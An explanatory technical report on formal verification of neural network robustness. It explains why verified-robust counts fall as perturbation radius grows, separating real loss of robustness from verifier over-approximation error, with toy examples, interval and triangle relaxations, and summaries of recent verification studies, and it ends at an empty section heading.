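# Why verified robustness falls as perturbations grow: lost robustness or a loose verifier

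## What does a count of verified inputs measure, and why can it fall?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input, such as slight shifts in the brightness of an image's pixels, do not change the network's answer. A proof has to cover all of these changes, while a test can try only some of them.

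Researchers usually choose a set of test inputs and a maximum size of change, then run a program called a verifier on each input. They count the inputs for which the verifier proves that the network's answer stays right under every allowed change, and report that count as a share of the set. The share falls, often steeply, when they allow larger changes. For each input that drops out of the count, either the network gives a wrong answer under some of the larger changes, or its answers are all still right but the verifier can no longer prove it.

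### Scores, margins and balls

A classifier is a network that computes one score per class and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines such a network as a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each result, and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore "on" when it receives a positive number and "off" when it receives a negative one.

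The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means the model's answer is right. If the correct class "cat" scores 5.1 and the runner-up "dog" scores 3.8, the margin is 1.3.

The ε-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it, where ε is the perturbation radius. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A radius of 2/255 lets each number move up or down by at most two of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. The ball is therefore a box with 2^3,072 corners, and even its corners are too many to check one at a time.

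Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, state the robustness claim in the form used from here on. Write μ(x′) for the margin at an input x′. The network is robust at x, at radius ε, exactly when

m(ε) = min { μ(x′) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε } > 0.

The quantity m(ε) is the worst-case margin. An image that the network already misclassifies has a negative margin at x itself, so it is not robust at any radius. (Some papers flip the sign and look for the largest value of the wrong score minus the right one. The claim is the same.)

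### Three verdicts

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier as a function with three outputs: robustness proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. In this report, the corresponding terms are verified, refuted and unresolved. An input is unresolved if the verifier returned an inconclusive result, ran out of time or ran out of memory.

The field's annual competition scores tools in much the same way. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for an unresolved case, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers check each submitted counterexample by running it through the network.

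One benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that went on to win the competition, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For one network, the tool verified 6,604 images and timed out on 658. The other 2,738 are not robust, including 1,646 that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. The number of truly robust images is therefore between 6,604 and 7,262.

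That reasoning assumes the verifier is sound, meaning it never returns "verified" for an input that is not robust. A complete verifier would also decide every case if it had unlimited time and memory, while an incomplete one may return "unresolved" however long it runs. Even when an algorithm is sound on paper, the software that implements it may not be. Troxell and colleagues found a bug in a popular verifier that made it report non-robust cases as robust, which the developers have since corrected. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits a different problem, which is that a proof about the full-precision model may not hold for the same model as deployed. Neither problem explains why a count falls as ε grows, and the rest of the argument assumes a sound verifier.

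### Why verifiers approximate

Exact verification of ReLU networks is inherently slow because there can be so many patterns of which neurons are on and which are off. Once a pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and looking for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to show that the problem is in the class NP, since a correctly guessed pattern can be checked with one linear program. A neuron is called unstable if its input range over the perturbation ball includes both negative and positive values, and n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

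No fast method is known for verifying all ReLU networks. Bollig gives a proof that translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause has a form such as "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 0 when all three variables are false and 1 otherwise, so a single neuron can evaluate a clause. A second expression, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, equals zero only when r is 0 or 1, and requiring it to be zero rules out inputs in between. The clause outputs can then sum to the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

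*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out flaws in the early proofs that verification is NP-complete but finds no reason to doubt the result. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification stays NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide. But this result describes the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool at the 2026 competition decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

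Incomplete verifiers avoid the explosion of patterns by working with a relaxation, a simpler and larger set that contains every value the network can produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this containment makes the method sound, and that the relaxation is tighter when it adds less extra volume. The verifier then computes a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the bound is positive, the input is verified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the offending values may lie in the part of the relaxation that the network never reaches. Many complete verifiers use the same bounds inside a branch-and-bound search, which splits the problem into smaller cases (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026).

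### Why the true count can only stay level or fall

As ε grows, each larger ball around an input contains the smaller ones, and the minimum of a function over a set is never higher than its minimum over part of that set. So m(ε) never rises as ε grows. The radius at which an input stops being robust is its critical radius, and the input is not robust at any larger radius. The number of robust inputs in a test set can therefore only stay level or fall as ε grows.

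Some decline therefore follows from the definition. The curve would fall even with a perfect verifier, so the fall alone is not evidence that the verifier is loose.

By the same argument, any input verified at one radius is robust at every smaller radius. If a tool times out on an image at 1/255 but verifies it at 2/255, the 2/255 result proves that the image is also robust at 1/255.

The verified count is a lower bound on the number of robust inputs, because every verified input is robust but the verifier may miss others that are. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) divides the robust inputs into those verified and those missed, and notes that nobody can observe the missed ones with an incomplete verifier. Its example shows how large the missed group can be. On one network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one verifier certified 14%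 of inputs and a second, which needs more computation, certified 22%. Running the first and then using the second on the remaining inputs certified 36%. The true robust share was at most 48%. The network, inputs and radius were the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the verifiers, including the second one's failure to converge on some inputs.

### The identity behind every falling count

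Let L(ε) be the verifier's lower bound, and define the over-approximation error e(ε) as the worst-case margin minus that bound. Then

L(ε) = m(ε) − e(ε), with e(ε) ≥ 0.

The equation is true by definition, but soundness adds the requirement that the error is never negative. A bound-based verifier verifies an input when L(ε) is positive, meaning the worst-case margin exceeds the error. An input drops out of the count because the margin shrinks, the error grows, or both. The verifier outputs L, which alone is not enough to determine the margin or the error.

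A toy case makes this concrete. It borrows an idea from Troxell and colleagues, who build networks around pairs of ReLU neurons that share one input. Let the input be a single number s, starting at 0 and free to move anywhere between −ε and ε. Network A has the margin

0.5 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s).

Both networks start from a margin of 1.5. In network A, the first ReLU term is never smaller than the second, so the margin never drops below 0.5 and the network is robust at every radius. Network B's margin is 1.5 − 2s, which reaches zero at s = 0.75.

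Interval arithmetic bounds both networks by tracking only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) says this incomplete verifier needs the least computation. For network A at radius ε (up to 1), the first ReLU is at least 1 − ε and the second is at most ε, so the lower bound is 0.5 + (1 − ε) − ε = 1.5 − 2ε. No single s produces both extremes, but interval arithmetic does not account for this. Network B has the same bound, and there it is exact.

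| Radius ε | Verifier's bound, A and B | Worst-case margin, A | Error, A | Worst-case margin, B | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The verifier's output is identical for the two networks at every radius in the table, and both drop out of the verified count at 0.75. Network B has lost its robustness at that radius, but Network A remains robust at every radius. Network A's bound fell because its true margin shrank and the verifier's error grew, each by 0.75 between radius 0.25 and radius 1.00.

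Real networks have thousands of neurons and no such simple formulas, but both terms of the identity still tend to lower the count as ε grows. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that incomplete verifiers commonly lose more precision, and so fail more often, as the network gets deeper or ε gets larger.

### Why it matters which cause is at work

The two causes need different remedies. If the worst-case margin has become negative, a better verifier cannot verify the input, and the network itself needs changing, for example by retraining it for robustness. If the verifier's error has grown, the network may be fine, and the verifier needs tighter relaxations or a better search. An engineer who mistakes one cause for the other may discard a good network or deploy a fragile one.

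Timeouts also affect comparisons between networks. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark mentioned earlier, a wider version of the same network looks less robust because it had 6,028 verified images, against 6,604 for the narrower one. But it also had 1,433 timeouts, against 658, so its true count lies between 6,028 and 7,461. That range includes every possible count for the narrower network, 6,604 to 7,262, so the verified counts do not establish which network is more robust.

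The ambiguity appears in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which verifies a network that predicts voltages in an electric power grid. The property was that each predicted voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value, so the distance to the nearest limit serves as the margin. At ε = 0.01, the verifier proved 82.7% of the outputs safe and left 17.3% unresolved. At 0.02, it proved 54.5% safe and left 43.9% unresolved. At 0.05, it proved only 2.2% safe and left 96.7% unresolved, and at 0.10 it left all of them unresolved.

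Tumlin and colleagues explain this drop in two ways. They write that the model's predictions "become unreliable" beyond a perturbation of about 2%. Elsewhere they write that larger perturbations require either tighter verification methods or more robust models, and they link the rising computation time to a rapid increase in unstable neurons. Their figures support only the second, more cautious explanation. At 0.02, about 1.6% of outputs were neither verified nor unresolved, presumably because the tool had found them unsafe, and by the nested-ball argument those outputs are still unsafe at 0.10. The tool reached no verdict on the rest at 0.10, so the true safe share there could be anywhere from zero to 98.4%.

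## How quickly does real robustness fall as the perturbation grows?

In the power-grid example, the verifier left so many outputs unresolved that the true number of unsafe ones stayed unknown. The worst-case margin m(ε) does not depend on any verifier, so the way it changes with ε shows how much of a fall in verified robustness can be real. It equals the ordinary margin at ε = 0 and reaches zero at the critical radius.

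### An estimate from the gradient

The gradient g of the margin at x is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. The slope g_i is the rate at which the margin rises when input number i increases. For a small change δ,

μ(x + δ) ≈ μ(x) + Σ g_i δ_i.

Under the ℓ∞ norm the changes are independent, so the sum is lowest when every input number moves by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin, and each term then contributes −ε|g_i|. So

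m(ε) ≈ μ(x) − ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, is the sum of the absolute slopes. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the worst perturbation in the same way and notes that small changes to many coordinates can add up to a large shift in score.

Suppose the earlier image, whose "cat" score beats "dog" by 1.3, is a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the absolute slopes for its 3,072 numbers average 0.05, they sum to about 154. Moving one number by 2/255 changes the margin by only 0.0004, but moving every number that far in its worst direction lowers the margin by 1.2, to 0.1. The estimated critical radius, μ(x)/‖g‖₁, is about 2.2/255 here.

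The runner-up is not always the first class to overtake the top one. Suppose "frog" trails "cat" by 2.0, but the absolute slopes of that gap sum to 300. The estimated crossing is then at 1.7/255, a smaller radius than for "dog". A careful estimate therefore uses the smallest radius across all the wrong classes.

The estimate is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, because the slopes are the same everywhere. For other networks, it relies on slopes measured at a single point.

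### A guarantee from the steepest slope

A Lipschitz bound replaces the slope at x with the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. Let K be the largest value that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient takes in the ball. Along a straight line from x to any other point in the ball, the margin cannot fall faster than K per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so

m(ε) ≥ μ(x) − Kε.

The input is robust whenever the right-hand side is positive. Finding K requires searching the whole ball, so practical methods usually use an upper bound on K, which weakens the guarantee further.

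*Neural Expansion* (2026) proves a related bound for the ℓ2 norm, which measures straight-line distance. A perturbation can change the class only if its length is at least the margin, minus a correction term, divided by a product of several factors. One factor is the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly the network can amplify a small input change. An ℓ2 radius is numerically larger than the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees. In CIFAR-10, the corners of an ℓ∞ box are √3,072, or about 55, times farther from the centre than its faces are, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.009.

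### Why both break down in a strongly non-linear network

Two more toy networks show what can go wrong. Each has a single input s, which starts at 0. Network C's margin is flat near the starting point and drops steeply after s = 0.1. Network D's margin drops steeply at first and then levels off at 0.5.

| Network | Margin at s | Critical radius, gradient estimate | Radius the Lipschitz bound guarantees | True critical radius |
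|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 − 10·ReLU(s − 0.1) | none | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D | 1.5 − 10·ReLU(s + 0.05) + 10·ReLU(s − 0.05) | 0.1 | just under 0.1 | none |

The gradient estimate errs in both directions, missing the drop in network C and predicting a failure in network D that does not occur. The Lipschitz bound is always valid, but it guarantees only half of C's true radius, and it guarantees D only up to about 0.1, although D is robust at every radius. The bound is itself a very simple verifier, with its own over-approximation error.

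In a ReLU network, the slopes change only where a neuron switches on or off, or where a different wrong class becomes the runner-up. If neither happens inside the ball, the gradient estimate is exact. Larger balls tend to contain more unstable neurons, so the estimate is most reliable at small radii. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with high probability, the gradient changes little within a ball around the input. But the proof is for networks with random weights, and training may make the gradient change more.

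### From one margin to a falling count

Write ε*ᵢ for the critical radius of input i, and set it to zero if the network misclassifies the input from the start. Then

true robust count at ε = number of inputs with ε*ᵢ > ε.

Each input lowers the number of robust inputs once, at its own critical radius. The drop between two radii is therefore the number of critical radii between them, and the curve is steeper where critical radii are closer together.

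Suppose 100 images have margins spread evenly from 2.0 to 2.2, and each worst-case margin falls by 50 per unit of ε. Their critical radii then run from 0.040 to 0.044. Between those radii, the number of robust images drops from 100 to zero, even though each worst-case margin falls steadily and by only 0.2.

### Measured critical radii on 12 small networks

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured how critical radii are distributed in practice. They used 12 fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST that also appear in other verification studies, all trained in the ordinary way. They tested each network on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding those it misclassified, which gave 2,301 network-image pairs.

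For each pair, the researchers searched a grid of 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. They used a complete branch-and-bound verifier and gave it an hour on one processor core for each attempt to verify a pair at a single radius.

An ordinary binary search tests the middle radius, discards half of the range and repeats. It works badly when a query times out, because a timeout doesn't show which half to discard. The team used a variant called k-binary search, which runs k queries at once at evenly spaced radii. A proof of robustness at one radius also covers the smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius also rules out robustness at the larger ones, so the search cancels the queries that either result makes redundant.

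Bosman and colleagues compared five values of k from 1 to 16 on the training images, and all gave the same critical radii. Ordinary binary search (k = 1) needed 12.7 queries per pair on average and 74 in the worst case. With k = 2, the average was 11.8 and the worst case 19. Average elapsed time fell from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds per pair, although total processor time rose from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. They chose k = 2 for the main results, which took about 8,100 processor-hours.

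For 61 of the 2,301 pairs (just over 2.6%), at least one query failed between the largest verified radius and the smallest refuted one. The paper calls these critical terminations. For all the other pairs, the search located the critical radius to within one grid step of 0.002. Almost all of the decline in these networks' verified counts is therefore a real loss of robustness.

Real robustness can fall quickly. On the training images, the network *net* was robust on 100% of its correctly classified images at radius 0.012 and on 49% at radius 0.04, which is about ten brightness steps. Another network, *relu_4_1024*, fell from 93% to 66%, so it was less robust than *net* at the smaller radius but more robust at the larger one. The smallest critical radius for *net* was 0.013 and the average was 0.042, so many images failed within a narrow range. For *relu_4_1024*, the smallest was 0.005 and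 the average was 0.073, so its robustness began to fall earlier but fell more slowly.

### The shape of the decline

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the critical radii follow a bell curve. If M is the median critical radius and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, the robust share at radius ε is

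1 − Φ((ln ε − ln M)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean and standard deviation that Bosman and colleagues report for one network, *relu_9_200*, imply a median of about 0.064 and an s of about 0.5. With those values the robust share is 92% at radius 0.032, 50% at 0.064 and 8% at 0.128. The count hardly moves at small radii, then falls quickly around the median, and a few very robust images form a long tail.

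The log-normal distribution is a useful description, but the evidence for it is modest. When the team added 400 further images for five of the networks, the statistical test no longer supported it. They attribute this to how the test behaves on large samples of discrete values. A larger sample also makes a real departure from log-normality easier to detect, so their explanation may be incomplete. The 100-image and 400-image distributions did not differ significantly, and neither did those for training and test images.

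The researchers leave open why the distribution should be log-normal, but suggest that gradients may be involved, since earlier work found that gradients in trained networks are close to log-normal. The first-order estimate, ln ε* ≈ ln μ(x) − ln ‖g‖₁, offers a possible explanation. If the gradient norms were log-normal and the margins varied much less, the critical radii would be roughly log-normal too. The researchers did not test this explanation.

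An image's critical radius also depends on the network. The rank correlation between two networks' critical radii averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that the images ranked in the same order on both networks. Some images have a small critical radius on most networks, but an image with a small radius on one network can have a much larger one on another.

### When the critical radius cannot be pinned down

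Bosman and colleagues define the verification gap for an image as the smallest refuted radius minus the largest verified radius. The true critical radius lies between the two. If every query succeeds, the gap is one grid step. Failed queries can make it much wider.

They then repeated the search on harder cases, including adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs that an attack has perturbed to cause mistakes. The strongest training attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the input over many small steps. The harder cases also included networks for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. For these two datasets, the team ran α,β-CROWN on graphics processors with ordinary binary search, a grid step of 1/255 (about 0.0039) and the same one-hour limit.

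The table gives some of the results on test images. "No query resolved" is the share of images for which the verifier reached no verdict at any radius it tried.

| Network | Training | Critical terminations | No query resolved | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nn*, MNIST | ordinary | 4.9% | 0% | 0.002 |
| *nn*, MNIST | PGD | 35.1% | 0% | 0.003 |
| *cnn_deep_game*, GTSRB | ordinary | 85.4% | 0% | 0.016 |
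| *cnn_deep_game*, GTSRB | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| *conv_big*, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 39.1% | 21.9% | 0.007 |
| *conv_big*, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 50.9% | 47.2% | 0.046 |

A gap of 0.048 is about 12 brightness steps, six times the radius of 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 benchmark described earlier. Within a gap that wide, a fall in the number of images verified as robust gives little information about how many actually are. The average gap also makes the CIFAR-10 results look better than they are, because it leaves out images for which the verifier resolved no query. A low rate of critical terminations can mislead for the same reason. When another CIFAR-10 network, *resnet_4b*, was trained with one form of adversarial training, only 3.3% of images had critical terminations, but the verifier resolved no query for 59.5%.

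The researchers concluded that complete verification took too much computation to give reliable distributions for the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks, so they dropped the convolutional networks for both datasets and the fully connected CIFAR-10 network from further analysis. Most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks did not fit a log-normal curve. The test results for the other two datasets were mixed, and with gaps this wide, we can learn little from them about the true shape of the distributions.

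Bosman and colleagues found that PGD training raised the average verified radius of *nn* on test images from 0.031 to 0.268. The average gap was at most 0.003, much smaller than the increase, so the gain is real. For *convMedG*, a convolutional MNIST network, PGD training at radius 0.1 raised the average verified radius only from 0.127 to 0.133. Adding the average gaps of 0.016 and 0.053 puts the true averages at roughly 0.127 to 0.143 for the ordinary network and 0.133 to 0.186 for the adversarially trained one. Because these ranges overlap, training may have improved the true average substantially or not at all.

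Adversarial training also made verification harder. For *nn*, 59 times as many queries timed out after PGD training as after ordinary training. One exception was an MNIST network trained on a verifier's own bounds. Its average gap was half that of its ordinarily trained counterpart.

The failed queries cluster around the critical radius, and the identity L(ε) = m(ε) − e(ε) suggests why. Just below the critical radius, the worst-case margin is close to zero, so even a small error makes the proof fail, and the verifier has to split the problem into many more cases. Just above it, counterexamples exist but may occupy only a tiny part of the ball, so they can be hard to find.

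### Reusing work from one radius to the next

A radius search repeats nearly the same verification query many times, and most verifiers start from scratch each time. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep part of the work from earlier queries. During branch and bound, the verifier tries combinations such as "neuron 3 on, neuron 7 off". When it proves that a combination cannot contain a counterexample, it records it as a conflict.

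A conflict learned at one radius holds at every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. If no counterexample in the ball of radius 0.08 has neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, none in the ball of radius 0.04 does either. The conflict may not hold at a larger radius, because the larger ball may contain new counterexamples. A binary search moves both up and down, so for each query the verifier reuses conflicts only from earlier queries at larger radii. A separate logic solver checks the current combination of neuron states against these conflicts, which lets the verifier skip branches they rule out.

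The team added this method to the Marabou verifier and searched for the critical radii of 1,000 MNIST test images on one fully connected network, to a precision of 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. The number of images whose radius Marabou determined within the time limit rose from 160 to 185, which left 815 without a precise radius. That low total probably reflects the verifier and its time limit more than the network. Bosman and colleagues had studied what appears to be the same network, *net_256x2*, and found a verified radius for all 199 of its correctly classified images, though on a grid twice as coarse.

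In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) reuse more of the earlier run at another radius, including its search tree. They write each query as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with a general-purpose solver. They tested this on ten MNIST images and three small networks, again with a one-hour limit.

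When the network was robust at both radii, reuse cut the average time by 89% to 97%, depending on the network. On one network, the average fell from 538 to 16 seconds. Starting from a verified radius also let the solver decide 170 queries that had previously timed out. But when the network was not robust at either radius, the average time rose from 142 to 731 seconds.

The researchers caution that their baseline solver is not state of the art. It has no attack for finding counterexamples quickly, and a modern verifier might have solved many of those 170 queries without help. Both 2026 radius-search experiments also used small MNIST networks, while the widest gaps in the 2025 study were on convolutional and adversarially trained networks.

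## How does a verifier's error grow with the perturbation?

How far the verified count falls below the true count depends on how quickly the over-approximation error e(ε) grows with ε. The growth rate varies by verifier and network, but a two-neuron network is enough to show how the error grows.

That network has the margin

μ(s) = Γ + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s),

where s starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −ε and ε. With Γ = 0.5 it is network A from the first section. Troxell and colleagues build the same pairs into convolutional networks, where two channels apply one filter to the image and then add different constants.

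The difference between the two ReLU terms is 0 when s is below −1, rises to 1 as s goes from −1 to 0, and stays at 1 after that. The worst-case margin is therefore

m(ε) = Γ + 1 − ε up to ε = 1, and m(ε) = Γ from there on.

With Γ = 0.2, the true margin falls from 1.2 to 0.2 and then stays level, so the input is robust at every radius. With Γ = −0.3, the true margin reaches zero at ε = 0.7, where the input actually stops being robust.

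### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the interval arithmetic of the first section one layer at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each range by its centre c and its radius. Here we call that radius the half-width, δ, to avoid confusion with the perturbation radius. At the input, each centre is the original pixel value and each half-width is ε.

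A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds constants b changes these to

new c = Wc + b, new δ = |W|δ,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The signs have to go because an input that varies by δ in both directions widens the result by the same amount whether its weight is 2 or −2. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range separately, so a range from −1 to 3 becomes a range from 0 to 3. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

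In the two-neuron network, with ε at most 1, the ranges are as follows.

| Quantity | ReLU(s + 1) | ReLU(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Range before ReLU | 1 − ε to 1 + ε | −ε to ε |
| Range after ReLU | 1 − ε to 1 + ε | 0 to ε |
| Centre after ReLU | 1 | ε/2 |
| Half-width after ReLU | ε | ε/2 |

The last layer has weights 1 and −1 and adds Γ, so the margin's centre is Γ + 1 − ε/2 and its half-width is ε + ε/2. This gives a lower bound of Γ + 1 − 2ε. When ε exceeds 1, the first ReLU's lower end stays at zero and the bound becomes Γ − ε. The error is exactly ε in both ranges.

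With Γ = 0.2, intervals verify the input only below ε = 0.6, although it is robust at every radius. With Γ = −0.3, they verify it only below ε = 0.35, half the true critical radius.

Gowal and colleagues reduce the error slightly by merging the last layer with the margin. Suppose the correct class scores 2h and the wrong class scores h, where h lies between 1 and 3. Bounding the two scores separately gives a lower bound on the margin of 2 − 3 = −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of 2h − h = h, which is at least 1. Bounding values separately causes the same kind of error at every earlier layer, where this merging is not available.

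### What intervals leave out

The error arises because IBP keeps a range for each neuron but no record of which values can occur together.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, isolate this loss by studying networks without any ReLUs. Such a network only multiplies by one matrix after another, so the exact half-width of its output comes from multiplying the matrices together and then removing the minus signs:

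exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε, intervals: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε.

Here ε stands for a vector with the same entry for every input. The exact formula takes absolute values only after combining terms, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at each layer, which prevents this cancellation. Both half-widths are proportional to ε, and so is the error. Even a network with no unstable neurons can therefore have a large interval error, which starts to grow as soon as ε is above zero.

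Depth makes this much worse. For example, applying a layer that turns two numbers a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 twice returns the original numbers, so after any even number of these layers the true half-width is still ε. But IBP multiplies the half-width by √2 at each layer, so its ranges are 32 times too wide after 10 layers and 1,024 times too wide after 20. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that this exponential growth can happen even when the true range does not grow, and connects it to the "wrapping effect", a known problem in computing guaranteed solutions of dynamical systems.

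Mao and colleagues measure the lost precision by a network's tightness, which is the exact width of the output range divided by the width that IBP computes. For a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden neurons, they calculate a tightness of about 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times the exact width. Tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width and falls exponentially with its depth.

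ReLU networks behave similarly. The team trained a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks at radius 2/255 and measured a tightness of 0.001 in the limit of very small balls, where the network is linear. If an image on such a network had an estimated critical radius of 2.2/255, as in the earlier "cat" example, intervals would stop verifying it at roughly a thousandth of that radius.

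Tightness measured in the limit of tiny balls would be a poor guide to larger ones if it changed quickly with ε. Mao and colleagues tested this on a small MNIST network, using a mixed-integer solver to compute the exact ranges. The small-ball tightness was within about 0.5% of the exact tightness up to ε = 0.05 and within 2.2% at ε = 0.1. The interval range was an almost constant multiple of the true range, so the error grew roughly in proportion to the true range.

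Troxell and colleagues report much larger errors for 16 cases in a standard benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks. In each case, the gap between the interval bound and the smallest margin they could find by sampling the ball was at least 200,000 times that margin. These ratios were several orders of magnitude above those in the rest of the benchmark, although such a ratio can be large partly because the margin is close to zero.

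### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps the relation between a neuron's input and its output. The verifier can treat a neuron exactly if it stays on or stays off throughout the ball, because the neuron is then linear. Only unstable neurons, which switch between on and off within the ball, need a relaxation.

Let an unstable neuron have an input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the bent ReLU line with three straight constraints on the output y:

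y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The three constraints enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU function itself. Everything in the problem is now linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin the relaxation allows. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, show that this is the smallest convex region that contains the function, so it is the best possible relaxation of one ReLU considered alone. (All methods that relax neurons one at a time share a limit for that reason.)

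In the running example, ReLU(s) is unstable at every radius above zero. Its input runs from −ε to ε, so its upper line is (s + ε)/2. The other neuron is stable up to ε = 1, where its output is simply s + 1. The margin is then at least

Γ + (s + 1) − (s + ε)/2 = Γ + 1 − ε/2 + s/2,

which is lowest at s = −ε, where it equals Γ + 1 − ε. That is exactly the true worst-case margin. The triangle contains points that the network cannot produce, but none of them lowers the minimum, because the upper line touches the ReLU function at s = −ε.

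Above ε = 1, the first neuron is unstable too. The relaxed minimum moves to s = −1, where ReLU(s + 1) is zero and the line allows ReLU(s) to be as large as (ε − 1)/2. The true value of ReLU(−1) is zero. The bound is now

Γ − (ε − 1)/2,

and the error is (ε − 1)/2. With Γ = 0.2, the triangle relaxation verifies the input only below ε = 1.4. At 1.4 it contains a false counterexample in which s is −1 and ReLU(s) is 0.2. With Γ = −0.3, robustness ends at 0.7, well before any error appears, so the triangle's answer is exact.

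Splitting the problem at s = 0 removes the error. When s is zero or less, ReLU(s) is zero and the margin is Γ + ReLU(s + 1), which is at least Γ. When s is zero or more, both neurons are on and the margin is Γ + 1. With Γ = 0.2, the margin is positive in both cases at every ε, which completes the proof that the relaxation alone could not complete. This is branch and bound with a single split. The split would not be enough with plain intervals, because for positive s they still combine the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other.

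### The size of one triangle

The vertical gap between the upper line and the ReLU function is how much a neuron's output can differ from its true value. The gap grows as z increases to zero, because the line slopes upward while ReLU stays flat. It shrinks past zero, because ReLU rises faster than the line. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) uses this same quantity as the width of the relaxation.

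If the input range has centre c and half-width δ, then l = c − δ and u = c + δ. The neuron is unstable only when δ is larger than |c|. Substituting gives

largest gap = 0 if δ ≤ |c|, and (δ² − c²)/(2δ) if δ > |c|.

For a neuron with c = 0.2:

| Half-width δ | Input range | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.267 |

Doubling the half-width from 0.3 to 0.6 more than triples the gap. The gap starts to grow once δ exceeds |c|, at first by one unit for each unit of δ. The rate then falls towards one half, so the gap is close to δ/2 for very wide ranges.

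### Linear bound propagation

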